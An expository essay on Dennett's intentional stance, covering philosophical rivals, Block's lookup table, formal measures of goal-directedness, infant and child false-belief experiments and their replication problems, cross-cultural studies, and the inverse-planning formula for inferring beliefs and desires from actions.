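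The definition explains why ascribing beliefs to the lectern is a mistake. "It stays put" already describes everything the lectern does, and adding beliefs about the civilised world only makes the description longer. The definition also allows for error. Someone who needs an exact copy of a picture must list every wrong dot, but someone else may only care that it shows bars with about a quarter of the dots wrong. We usually treat people in the second way, expecting them to do the sensible thing most of the time without listing their lapses in advance.

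### A chess player made of dots

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a single rule determines each cell's next state. If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. Like the Martians, anyone who knows the rule and the present state of the grid can predict the future perfectly.

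Some groups of cells behave like objects. Five cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which changes shape as it moves diagonally across the grid. Another shape, an "eater", can destroy a glider in four ticks. As in the design stance, we can use what we know about these shapes to predict a good deal without calculating single cells, as long as no stray debris gets in the way.

A general-purpose computer could in principle be built in Conway's Game of Life, and it could run a chess program. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see all of it, the machine would be a hazy glow. An observer who didn't know what the machine was could apply Conway's rule without error and never find out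 that it was playing chess. But someone who guessed this, and worked out which arrangements of cells stood for which moves, could predict the next move by asking what would be good for White. Dennett compared the work of thinking of a good move in one's head with that of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

The chess prediction is riskier, as it is with any chess computer, and here debris may also break the machine mid-game. But it takes vastly less work, and Dennett thought the difference was about as large in ordinary life. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but nobody will ever predict this from physics alone.

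### Two readings of Ella

If real patterns can contain noise, two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy picture. Jones bets on the plain bars and expects to be wrong, say, a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise and is wrong only one time in twenty, but has to do much harder calculations. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his quicker method lets him make more bets. Both patterns are real, and which is better to use depends on how much calculation a person can do and how dangerous the mistakes would be.

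Dennett then supposed that Brown and Jones are interpreting a woman called Ella. They ascribe large and broadly similar sets of beliefs and desires to her, but the sets differ in some details. Both men usually predict her behavior correctly, and they are about equally accurate. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither can use the results to improve his interpretation. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

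Suppose that she does. Dennett denied that this would show that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can count the case as noise, just as Brown did when he predicted her dinner order wrongly. This isn't a special excuse, since both men always expected to be wrong some of the time. A close look at Ella's brain in the last few seconds, or even earlier, might have shown what was coming. But looking that closely would have meant abandoning the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both men had deliberately ignored such details to make prediction manageable. Dennett concluded that two different systems of beliefs and desires could each predict her well, with no deeper fact about which one was really hers.

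This does not make every interpretation acceptable. Someone who insists that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil, and so didn't believe the gun was loaded, must then explain why she had that fantasy, and the explanations soon become longer than the behaviour they explain. Dennett also didn't expect wildly different interpretations of the same person to do equally well. In 1981 he called that possibility practically negligible for humans, citing the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where a longer coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it. Brown's and Jones's interpretations agree about most of Ella's life, so this argument doesn't rule out their doing equally well.

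The two interpretations were tested on Ella's dinners, but they differ about suicide, which matters far more to someone who wants to help her. A friend who follows Brown and is wrong will have an awkward conversation with her, while one who follows Jones and is wrong may lose her. The friend can't use their accuracy records to decide which risk to take, because those records count a prediction about suicide the same as one about lobster. The friend has to judge how bad each mistake would be, and neither interpretation includes that judgement.

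### Other views of what beliefs are

Dennett placed himself in the middle of a range of philosophers. He thought they all agreed that folk psychology is popular, and mostly agreed that it predicts well, but disagreed about why.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are sentences written in the brain in a "language of thought". On this view, there is an exact pattern of beliefs inside the head, but ordinary people see it imperfectly because slips and distractions obscure it. The boy at the lemonade stand believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents if the corresponding sentence is stored in the right way in his brain, regardless of what his customers find it useful to say about him. This gives a clear answer to the dispute over Ella, since at most one of the two interpretations could match the sentences in her brain. It also explains why we can put beliefs into words neatly,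 and why one belief leads to another much as one sentence follows from another.

Dennett took Fodor's idea of a language of thought seriously because a finite brain can learn new words, theories and habits almost without limit, and in 1981 language was the only known system of representation that could be extended in this way. He expected some loose version of the idea to prove correct, but he denied that it had to be. It is well established that we can predict people by ascribing beliefs to them, but the claim that their brains contain a second pattern with the same structure needs its own evidence. By 1991 Dennett supported a different explanation of why beliefs look so neat. Words come in separate units, so when people put a complicated state of mind into words, it looks more definite than it is.

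Fodor and Ernie Lepore also attacked the assumption of rationality. Suppose people who believe that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, also believe that the match is off, but only in 87 per cent of cases. Ascribing beliefs would still have some predictive value, without anyone assuming that people are rational. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) asked how we would establish that figure. We might give people a true-or-false questionnaire and find that those who tick the first two statements reject the third 13 per cent of the time. We would then ask whether they had understood the questions, because rejecting the third statement is the best possible evidence that they didn't believe the first two. Looking for sentences in their brains wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because we would have to translate those sentences, and a translator also has to assume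 that they mostly make sense together. This reply is strong for such a simple inference but weaker for mistakes like the boy's subtraction.

Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher, agreed that folk psychology was a "marvelous intellectual achievement" but expected neuroscience to replace it with something better, which would mean that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. Dennett called this expectation a hunch. He agreed that a detailed enough account of the brain would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but doubted that it would be worth the trouble. If the new account were nearly as long as a list of every nerve cell's activity, people would keep talking about beliefs, just as they still talk about tables and chairs despite knowing about atoms.

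Donald Davidson's view was closest to Dennett's. He too thought that beliefs show up as a pattern in what people do and say, and that different interpretations may be equally good. But he compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison failed for Ella, because Brown and Jones make different bets, while switching temperature scales wouldn't change what anyone bets on.

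On Dennett's account, Richard Rorty thought the pattern was only in the eyes of the people who see it, and that people who use folk psychology encourage one another to think it works. Dennett replied that the same could be said of astrology, but that the two differ because astrologers have got rich by selling their predictions and never by betting on them. He later conceded that he had described Rorty unfairly.

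Dennett called his position "mild realism" and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A low centre of gravity helps keep a boat upright, even though nobody could find it by cutting the boat open. Fodor and Lepore had argued that if we don't really have beliefs, then beliefs can't have helped us survive. Dennett replied that the same argument would prove that a low centre of gravity can't stop a boat from capsizing. By then he regretted the label "mild realism" as a tactical mistake. He regretted even more having once let people call him an instrumentalist (someone who treats beliefs as useful fictions), because critics then used all the old arguments against instrumentalism on him.

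### Block's lookup table

On this account, whether something is a believer depends on how it behaves. The American philosopher Ned Block argued that behavior cannot be enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagined a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in that time. A large team of programmers goes through them all and records every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

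The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compared it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's brilliant moves are no evidence of the player's own ability. Block argued that programmers could also make a robot of this kind, since an intelligent creature could have senses that registered only a finite number of different inputs. If he is right, two things can behave identically in every situation although only one of them thinks, and we could not tell which one by predicting their behavior, however successfully.

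One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block estimates roughly that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim.

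This did not persuade Dennett. He thought that a theory of mind, like a theory of magnets, should describe regularities that actually exist, and that nobody needs to decide what to call things that could never occur. He also denied that looking up an answer shows a lack of intelligence. Sailors used to work out their position from tables of calculations that others had done in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies to remarks that somebody might make, they would still have been his jokes. If a brilliant talker turned out to be using a giant table, the conversation would still show somebody's intelligence, though we might wonder whose.

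This reply partly concedes the point. Anyone who takes the intentional stance towards the table will predict its answers very well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. If those beliefs and desires belong to anyone, they belong to Aunt Bertha or the programmers, as Block said, and we can discover this only from how the answers were produced.

Another of Block's examples doesn't need an impossibly large memory. A computer starts with the position and speed of every particle in your body, calculates how they will move, and uses the results to make a robot do whatever you would do. Block thought that when you do philosophy, the computer is only calculating the movements of particles in order to mimic you. The computer is much like Nozick's Martians with a robot attached. Dennett and Block would disagree about whether the robot believes anything, but the computer's calculation, like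 the light-and-muscle machine's, has no entry for what the person it copies wants.

### Measuring how well a goal fits

Dennett never said how much better than other stances the intentional stance has to predict something's behaviour before that thing counts as a believer. Computer scientists have since tried to quantify the comparison. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) distinguished a "device", which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, from an "agent", which does whatever best solves some problem. They then calculated how likely a system is to be an agent, given its behaviour, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. They tried this on objects moving around a small grid.

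*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) measures how much a supposed goal improves predictions over guessing at random. Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between two doors, knowing which one has milk behind it. Someone who gives each door an even chance needs one bit of information per choice to learn what she did. If she always goes for the milk, someone who knows her goal needs no further information, so the improvement is one bit. If she goes for it 80 per cent of the time, someone who expects that rate of slips needs about 0.28 of a bit less than the random guesser. If she picks the milk only half the time, knowing the goal doesn't help. The lectern also scores zero, because it can do only one thing and there is nothing to guess. Like Dennett's standard, this measure allows for mistakes, and several goals can share the top score.

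Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, proposed a different test, based on the system's internal states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters and has to act on probabilities.) Someone who wants to interpret a machine must say which belief each of its internal states stands for and what goal it has. The interpretation then has to meet two conditions. Whenever the machine receives an input, it must move to a state that stands for the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. And in every state, it must do what would best serve its goal if the belief assigned to that state were right.

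For example, suppose we interpret one state of a kitchen robot as a 50 per cent belief that there is milk in the fridge. The robot then hears a clink, which according to its model of the kitchen happens 80 per cent of the time when there is milk and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule the probability of milk is now 80 per cent, so the robot must move to a state that we have interpreted as an 80 per cent belief. If finding milk gains the robot 10 points and walking to the fridge loses it 1 point, going gains it 7 points on average, so it must go. If it doesn't go, or if it moves to a state that we have interpreted as a 60 per cent belief, the interpretation is wrong.

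Biehl and Virgo's test requires only that a robot's beliefs and actions be consistent with one another, so its model of the kitchen may be false. A robot that looks for milk in an empty fridge can pass if it believes there is milk inside. The interpretation doesn't have to help anyone predict anything, so the lectern also passes, with its one unchanging belief and its wish to stay where it is. The test also requires a complete account of how the system works inside, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption, and it doesn't allow for approximate reasoning. If the boy at the lemonade stand knows what a quarter is worth and wants to give the right change but subtracts badly, an interpretation that ascribes all of this to him will fail.

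## How people ascribe beliefs and desires: the experiments

Dennett supported his account of how people predict one another mostly with invented cases, such as the man under the tree and the mouse with the cheese. But according to his account, real people readily treat things as agents, assume that agents are sensible, and predict actions from beliefs and desires. Psychologists have tested all of these claims, and the first important experiment was published in 1944, well before he developed the account.

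### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. One described shapes going in and out of a rectangle, but she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

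Heider and Simmel asked a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people and then answer questions about them. Thirty-three said the disc went into the "house" out of fear or for protection. Thirty-four said the large triangle broke down the walls because it was furious that the other two had got away. When Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to 44 more women, all but two still saw human actions, but they no longer agreed on a story. One wrote about a prisoner and his executioner, another about parents quarrelling over a child. People apparently find agents in almost any movement of this kind, but they agree about what the agents want only if the movements form the right pattern.

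The shapes in the film had no desires, so no answer could be correct. The experiment shows how readily people take the intentional stance, but not how well they do it. The film had only one plot. About 75 years later, Ratajska and colleagues made 32 new videos for *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* and showed them to 66 people. According to the 2023 review *When shapes are more than shapes*, these videos, which ran 13 to 23 seconds, established that simple shapes can convey much more than a fight.

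When Heider and Simmel described the film for their readers, they wrote that the large triangle "chases" the disc. They explained that a purely geometrical description would be "too complicated and too difficult to understand". Dennett later made the same point with his noisy pictures of black bars.

### What infants expect of a moving circle

Babies can't describe what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look at it. An experimenter repeats an event until the baby loses interest, then changes something. Babies tend to look longer at events that are new or unexpected.

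Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with a cartoon. A small circle moved up to a rectangular block, went back, jumped over the block and touched a larger circle on the other side. After many repetitions the block disappeared. Some babies then saw the small circle make its usual jump, now over nothing, and others saw it go straight across. Babies who had learned only how the circle moves should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new. The twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump. Other babies had watched the same jumps with the block behind the small circle, out of its way, and they looked equally long whichever movement they saw. Because the circle had been jumping for no reason, they seem to have formed no expectation about how it would move.

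The finding has held up fairly well. Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, combined 15 papers on 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Across 36 sets of results, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by a modest 0.43 of a standard deviation, while the 17 control conditions showed no such difference. Wik also found signs that journals had published successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so the true effect may be smaller. Psychologists still argue about whether infants look longer because they are surprised or because the scenes differ visually.

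The title of the 1995 paper credited one-year-olds with the intentional stance, but two of the paper's writers soon retreated from this claim. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, pointed out that a baby can predict the circle's path without ascribing anything to the circle. The baby needs only a goal (touching the large circle), the actual obstacles, and the assumption that the action is the most sensible way past them to the goal. They called this the "teleological stance", from the Greek word for an end or purpose, and illustrated it with the chicken that crossed the road. The explanation "to get to the other side" gives the outcome that makes the crossing sensible, while "it wanted to be on the other side" ascribes a desire for that outcome to the chicken.

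On this view, infants assume that agents act rationally before they can attribute beliefs and desires to them. They can also use this assumption to infer things they haven't seen. In another experiment by the same group, which Wik describes, an agent jumped over a place where a screen hid whether there was a block. When the screen was removed to show no block, twelve-month-olds looked longer, as though they had worked out from the jump that something must be there. In a study of babies watching a person reach over a barrier for a ball, ten-month-olds understood the reach even if the person never got the ball, whereas eight-month-olds understood it only if the person succeeded. By ten months, then, babies can identify a goal that the action doesn't achieve.

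Infants also expect agents to save effort when choosing between actions. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for about 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took the harder way to its goal and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Expect People to Act Efficiently* describes a similar result with a person choosing between two toys, one harder to reach than the other. However, ten-month-olds have failed to show this expectation when an agent chose between identical objects at different distances.

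Ten-month-olds seem able to infer how much an agent wants something from the effort it will make to get it. Shari Liu and colleagues tested 80 of them in three experiments in 2017. In one, an agent climbed a medium slope to reach the first of two targets but refused a steep one. To reach the second target, it climbed a shallow slope but refused the medium one. It reached each target equally often, so babies could not infer a preference just by counting successes. When both targets then stood on level ground, the babies looked longer if the agent went to the second, which suggests they expected it to choose the first. If climbing the medium slope takes 5 points of effort, the first target is worth at least 5 to the agent and the second less than 5. The babies' expectations matched this ranking, though they need not have done any arithmetic. Researchers have since built models of adult judgements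 on the same principle of subtracting effort from reward.

Toddlers may use this when they judge helpers. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reports that preference and offers two explanations for it. The toddlers may favour agents who help with harder tasks, or they may have inferred that someone who tries to climb a steeper hill has a stronger desire to reach the top.

All of these babies could avoid the circle of beliefs and desires that worried Dennett, because they only had to assume that the agent's beliefs match the world. That assumption is usually a good one, but it misled the program in the kitchen.

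### The false-belief task

Experimenters testing whether someone ascribes beliefs to others need a case where the belief is false. If the belief is true, the person can correctly predict the believer's behavior from the facts alone.

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether a chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to ascribe mental states to others. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a man with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and she usually picked the photograph that showed a solution. In a comment published in 1978, Dennett objected that Sarah might be choosing what she would do herself, or matching things that usually go together. He suggested a more convincing test, in which the observer must recognize that someone has a mistaken belief and predict what they will do because of it. He thought small children already did this at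 Punch and Judy shows. The children see Judy climb out of a box while Punch's back is turned. When he gets ready to throw the box over a cliff, they squeal with delight because they know he thinks she is still inside. The philosophers Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman proposed much the same test in the same issue.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment in 1983. The report *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* summarises the story they used. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and leaves. While he is out, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. None of the three-year-olds consistently chose the blue cupboard, the correct answer, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

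Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 such studies in 2001. Children aged two and a half gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time. On average, children were right half the time at about three years and eight months, and did steadily better after that. Changes to the task, such as giving Maxi's mother a motive to trick him, made it easier at every age, but older children still did better than younger ones.

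The youngest children did much worse than chance, saying that Maxi would look where the chocolate really was. They do have some idea of what other people know, though. According to a review of the field, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, three-year-olds can say that a character who looked inside a box knows what it contains and that one who only touched it doesn't. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes the development of this understanding as gradual, starting with basic desires and progressing to false beliefs.

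This progress depends partly on the people children live with and the conversations they hear. Preschoolers do better if they have siblings at home or if their parents talk a lot about what people think and feel. In a study of five-year-old twins, environmental differences explained more of the variation in performance than genetic differences did.

### Whether infants already pass

The Maxi story is demanding for a three-year-old, who has to follow a plot, understand a question and resist pointing at the chocolate. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 56 fifteen-month-old infants on a version without words. The infants watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. In the crucial condition, the toy moved to the other box while the actor couldn't see. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy now was than when she reached into the one where she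 had left it. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* recounts, many took this to mean that infants expect people to act on their beliefs, while others looked for a simpler explanation.

A second kind of test measures where children look before anything happens. In a 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, most of the 20 two-year-olds looked towards the window that an actor with a false belief would be expected to reach through. The result became standard evidence for early mind-reading, although each condition had only ten children.

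Researchers who tried to replicate these results often could not. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, failed to replicate the original finding with a larger sample, even though some of the original researchers took part. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two failed replications with two- and three-year-olds. In one of them, the children looked mostly at the wrong door by one measure. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four wordless tests, and neither the anticipatory looking test nor the test based on interaction with an adult replicated. Kulke and Rakoczy surveyed 65 published and unpublished attempts and found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes.

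Some positive results remain. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants watched one rabbit open the box that held a toy someone wanted and another open the box where the toy had been before. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, 24 infants spent 58 per cent of their time looking at the one that opened the right box. When the rabbits wrongly thought the toy was still in the old box, another group spent 57 per cent looking at the rabbit that opened that box, trying to help but failing to get the toy. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, also concluded that toddlers judge such agents by their intentions. The differences are small, but it is hard to see how a child could produce them without keeping track of what the rabbits had seen.

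Infants may keep track of what someone has seen without ascribing a false belief to them. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) noted that infants could pass some of the tests by registering only that the actor doesn't know where the toy is. If they also expect people who don't know to get things wrong, they will expect the actor to reach into the wrong box. There is evidence that what infants ascribe differs from belief as adults understand it. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) let 16-month-olds see one person form a belief about where an object was, then brought in somebody else who had seen nothing. The infants expected the newcomer to act on the first person's belief. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that infants who pass the wordless tests ascribe no beliefs and are using an improved version of the teleological stance.

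To settle at least the simplest question, researchers from both camps formed a consortium, ManyBabies 2, and agreed on a design in advance. It tests whether toddlers distinguish between someone who knows something and someone who doesn't, which almost everyone expected them to do. Zimmer (2025) describes the method and results in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Adults and children aged 18 to 27 months watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of its two exits. The mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In one version the bear saw all of this, and in the other it was away while the mouse hid. The bear then entered the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye-tracker or webcam recorded which exit the viewer was watching.

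The 703 adults spent about 58 per cent of their looking time on the exit nearest the mouse when the bear knew where it was, and about 38 per cent when it didn't. The second figure is well below half, so adults apparently expected an ignorant bear to go to the wrong place, even though it had no reason to prefer either exit. The 521 toddlers looked at the mouse's exit more when the bear didn't know (about 66 per cent of their looking time) than when it did (about 56 per cent).

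*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), the consortium's own report, leaves open whether toddlers lack the distinction or only failed to show it. In many earlier failures, children hadn't looked ahead even during the warm-up, so the test could reveal little about what they were predicting. These toddlers did look ahead in the warm-up, and chose the right exit more often than chance. They seem to have expected the bear to go where the mouse was, regardless of what the bear had seen, which is the mistake three-year-olds make about Maxi. That doesn't explain why they did so more when the bear was ignorant, and nobody yet has a good explanation.

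The evidence that infants track an agent's goals and expect it to act efficiently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they ascribe beliefs. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, written by researchers whose replications had failed, called it an open question whether they do, and ManyBabies hasn't settled it. Nobody disputes that most children can pass a simple verbal false-belief task by about age five.

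### A theory of minds, or one's own mind as the model

Psychologists and philosophers have two main accounts of how people ascribe beliefs and desires. According to the "theory theory", which Alison Gopnik and Wellman defended in 1992, children develop an implicit theory of how minds work, much as they develop a theory of how objects fall. Their theory of minds includes principles such as "people look for things where they last saw them", and they revise it when its predictions fail. To predict the woman's walk, we apply these principles to what we know about her.

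According to the simulation theory, which the philosopher Robert Gordon proposed in 1986, we don't need principles about how minds work to predict what other people will do, because we can experiment with our own mind. To predict what a thirsty woman will do, we imagine being thirsty and having put a carton in the fridge last night. We let our own decision-making run on these pretended facts, and decide to go to the fridge. Instead of getting up, we predict that she will go. Stich's claim that we measure other people's mistakes against ourselves, as with Oscar and Otto, is similar in some ways, although Stich became one of simulation theory's main critics.

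The two accounts predict different errors. If we use our own mind as the model, our own knowledge and tastes should affect our predictions of people who don't share them, and they constantly do. Wang and Leslie, in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, tracked the gaze of preschoolers and adults and found that both tend to assume that other people believe what they themselves believe. But we should also be good at predicting any oddity that we share, and Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that we aren't. In one experiment, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right. Hardly anyone who hears the set-up predicts this, although most of us would presumably have done the same. Simulation theorists answer that imagining a row of stockings doesn't give the mind the same input as standing in front of one.

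Neither kind of error is decisive, and Wang and Leslie don't treat the leak as evidence of simulation. They regard it as a sensible starting assumption within our understanding of minds, since most beliefs about everyday things are true and so agree with ours. This is close to Dennett's rule of ascribing the truths that someone's experience has made available. But a predictor who follows the rule can ascribe only what they themselves take to be true, so an onlooker who is wrong about the milk will ascribe the same mistake to everyone else.

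Many researchers now think people both simulate other minds and apply a theory about them. To predict what a friend will do about a leaking roof, we might imagine having the leak ourselves, then correct for the fact that she hates spending money. The correction looks like theory. Dennett's procedure is neutral between the two methods, because it specifies what the predictor has to work out but not how the brain does it.

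### Explanations that mention neither belief nor desire

The experiments described so far tested whether people *can* ascribe beliefs and desires. The psychologist Bertram Malle studied whether they usually do, by collecting and sorting the explanations people give of behaviour. His results partly support Dennett. People first distinguish between what someone did on purpose and what happened to them. They explain a stumble by its causes, such as a loose carpet, but explain an intentional action mostly by the person's reasons, typically beliefs and desires.

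People also explain intentional actions in two other ways. They may cite the background of the reasons, for example that the woman went for milk because she grew up on a farm or is a creature of habit. Or they may cite what made the action possible, such as that someone had mended the fridge door. Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson found in 2007 that people give reasons more often for their own actions than for other people's, and cite background more often when explaining other people's. When people give reasons for their own actions, they also mention beliefs more than an observer would. The woman will tend to say "there was milk in the fridge", while her colleague will tend to say that she wanted some.

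Malle and Knobe had earlier asked people what makes an action intentional. Their answers included belief and desire, but also that the person has formed an intention, is aware of what they are doing and, for difficult actions, has the skill. Someone can want milk and believe it is in the fridge all afternoon without deciding to get up, so ordinary people seem to treat the decision as separate from the belief and the desire.

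The Canadian philosopher Kristin Andrews goes further, arguing that predicting people is different from explaining them, and that we usually predict what people will do without considering their beliefs and desires. We expect the waiter to bring the menu because he is a waiter. We expect a colleague who has gone to the kitchen at four every day this year to go at four today, and we expect a generous friend to pay for the coffee. In her view, we predict from roles, habits and traits, and turn to beliefs and desires mainly when someone surprises us. The answers of Heider and Simmel's students fit her account rather well. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of 36 called it aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Even those who thought the other two shapes had provoked it by teasing saw it as a bully.

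A defender of Dennett can answer that ascribing a trait often involves ascribing a desire. To call someone generous is partly to say that they want other people to do well, and the habit of going to the kitchen at four presumably comes partly from thirst. Predictions from habit also fail as soon as something changes, just as the copied rule about walking to the fridge fails once the fridge has moved. These points support the usefulness of ascribing beliefs and desires, but they don't show that people do it all day, and Andrews seems right that they mostly don't.

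This matters for anyone trying to learn what people want by copying the human method, because people can often predict everyday behavior correctly while learning almost nothing about wants. For example, a customer can correctly expect a waiter to bring a menu without learning anything about what the waiter would like.

### Making people predictable

The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks that accounts like Dennett's leave out half of the reason folk psychology works. Besides reading people, we train them and ourselves to be readable. On this view, ascribing a belief or desire to someone partly means holding them to it. A child who says she wants the red cup and then throws it on the floor soon hears that she asked for the cup. An adult who says "I'll be there at six" gives others a prediction and takes on an obligation to make it come true. If he doesn't come, they will ask him to explain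 himself rather than simply revise their view of what he wanted.

Zawidzki calls the general process "mindshaping" and thinks it came first. Working out the beliefs and desires of a stranger who could think anything would be nearly impossible in the time available. Imitation, teaching, shared customs and the punishment of oddness make people more alike, which narrows what any of them might be thinking. Ascribing beliefs then becomes manageable among people whom the same community has already shaped.

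If McGeer and Zawidzki are right, the intentional stance succeeds partly because it changes the people it is used on. Dennett's customer with the two-egg omelet is a small example. Even an observer who only watches will find people more consistent because others have asked them what they want. Similarly, Csibra and Gergely noticed that a child who thinks only in terms of goals and obstacles can change what someone does by blocking the way, and that ascribing beliefs and desires lets the child also do so by informing, promising and pleading.

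### Where people avoid speaking of others' thoughts

Most of the experiments took place in North America and Europe, where parents ask small children questions such as why grandma is sad. In several Pacific societies, adults regard this sort of talk as pointless or rude. The anthropologist Joel Robbins reports that the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea say one can't know what is in another person's heart, and that they avoid guessing aloud. Anthropologists have described similar attitudes elsewhere in Papua New Guinea and in Samoa, which they call "the opacity of other minds".

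Anthropologists disagree about why people in some societies say they can't know others' thoughts. These people may think less about what others are thinking, or they may think about it just as much but have a rule against saying so. Webb Keane, among others, favours something like the second reading, because people wouldn't need a rule against something they never did. People in these societies also lie, keep secrets and suspect one another of both, which would be hard to do without some idea of what others believe.

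Tests of children have given mixed results. In 2005 Tara Callaghan and colleagues gave a simple false-belief task to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and most five-year-olds passed in all five places. But when Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble tested a larger group of Samoan children some years later, most did not pass until about eight, and about a third of those between ten and thirteen still failed. The tasks were not identical, and children who have learned not to speculate about other people's thoughts may do badly when a stranger asks them to. Still, conversation about minds seems to help children elsewhere, so its absence may well slow Samoan children down.

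Adults differ in how much weight they give to what someone meant to do. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues told people in ten societies about acts such as taking someone else's bag, on purpose or by mistake. In Los Angeles, people judged the act much more harshly if it was done on purpose. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people tend to avoid talking about others' thoughts, intention made very little difference to their judgments.

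None of these studies has found a society in which people can't see that others pursue goals, or in which adults never consider that someone might be wrong about the facts. These two abilities seem to be shared across societies, and the first appears within the first year of life. Societies differ in how early children can put a false belief into words, how often adults mention beliefs when a role or trait would explain the behavior, and whether an innocent mistake excuses someone. A helper that had learned about people only in Los Angeles would therefore predict the Yasawan's walk to the fridge quite well, but might badly misjudge whether he wanted an apology from the person who had accidentally finished the milk.

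## Inverse planning: the stance as a calculation

A machine can use the intentional stance only if someone replaces words such as "sensible" and "likely" with numbers. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed a way to do this in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). A planner uses beliefs and desires to choose an action, and an observer doing inverse planning starts from the action and works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible. The observer needs a formula that predicts actions from beliefs and desires, and a rule for using that formula to infer beliefs and desires from actions.

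### From beliefs and desires to actions

The usual formula for predicting an action is:

P(a | b, d) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here a is an action, b is what the person believes and d is what they desire. The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that someone with that belief and that desire will take that action. V is the action's expected value, which is the points it would earn them on average if their belief were right, minus the effort it takes. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to a power, which turns any score into a positive number. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate exp(β × V) for every action the person could take, then divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

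The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose again that milk is worth 10 points to the woman in the kitchen and the walk costs her 1. If she is sure there is milk in the fridge, going is worth 9 and staying is worth 0. With β at 0 she goes half the time, with β at 0.1 she goes 71 per cent of the time, and with β at 1 she stays at her desk about once in 8,100 times. If she thinks there is only one chance in ten of finding milk, going is worth 0 on average, so she is equally likely to go or stay whatever β is.

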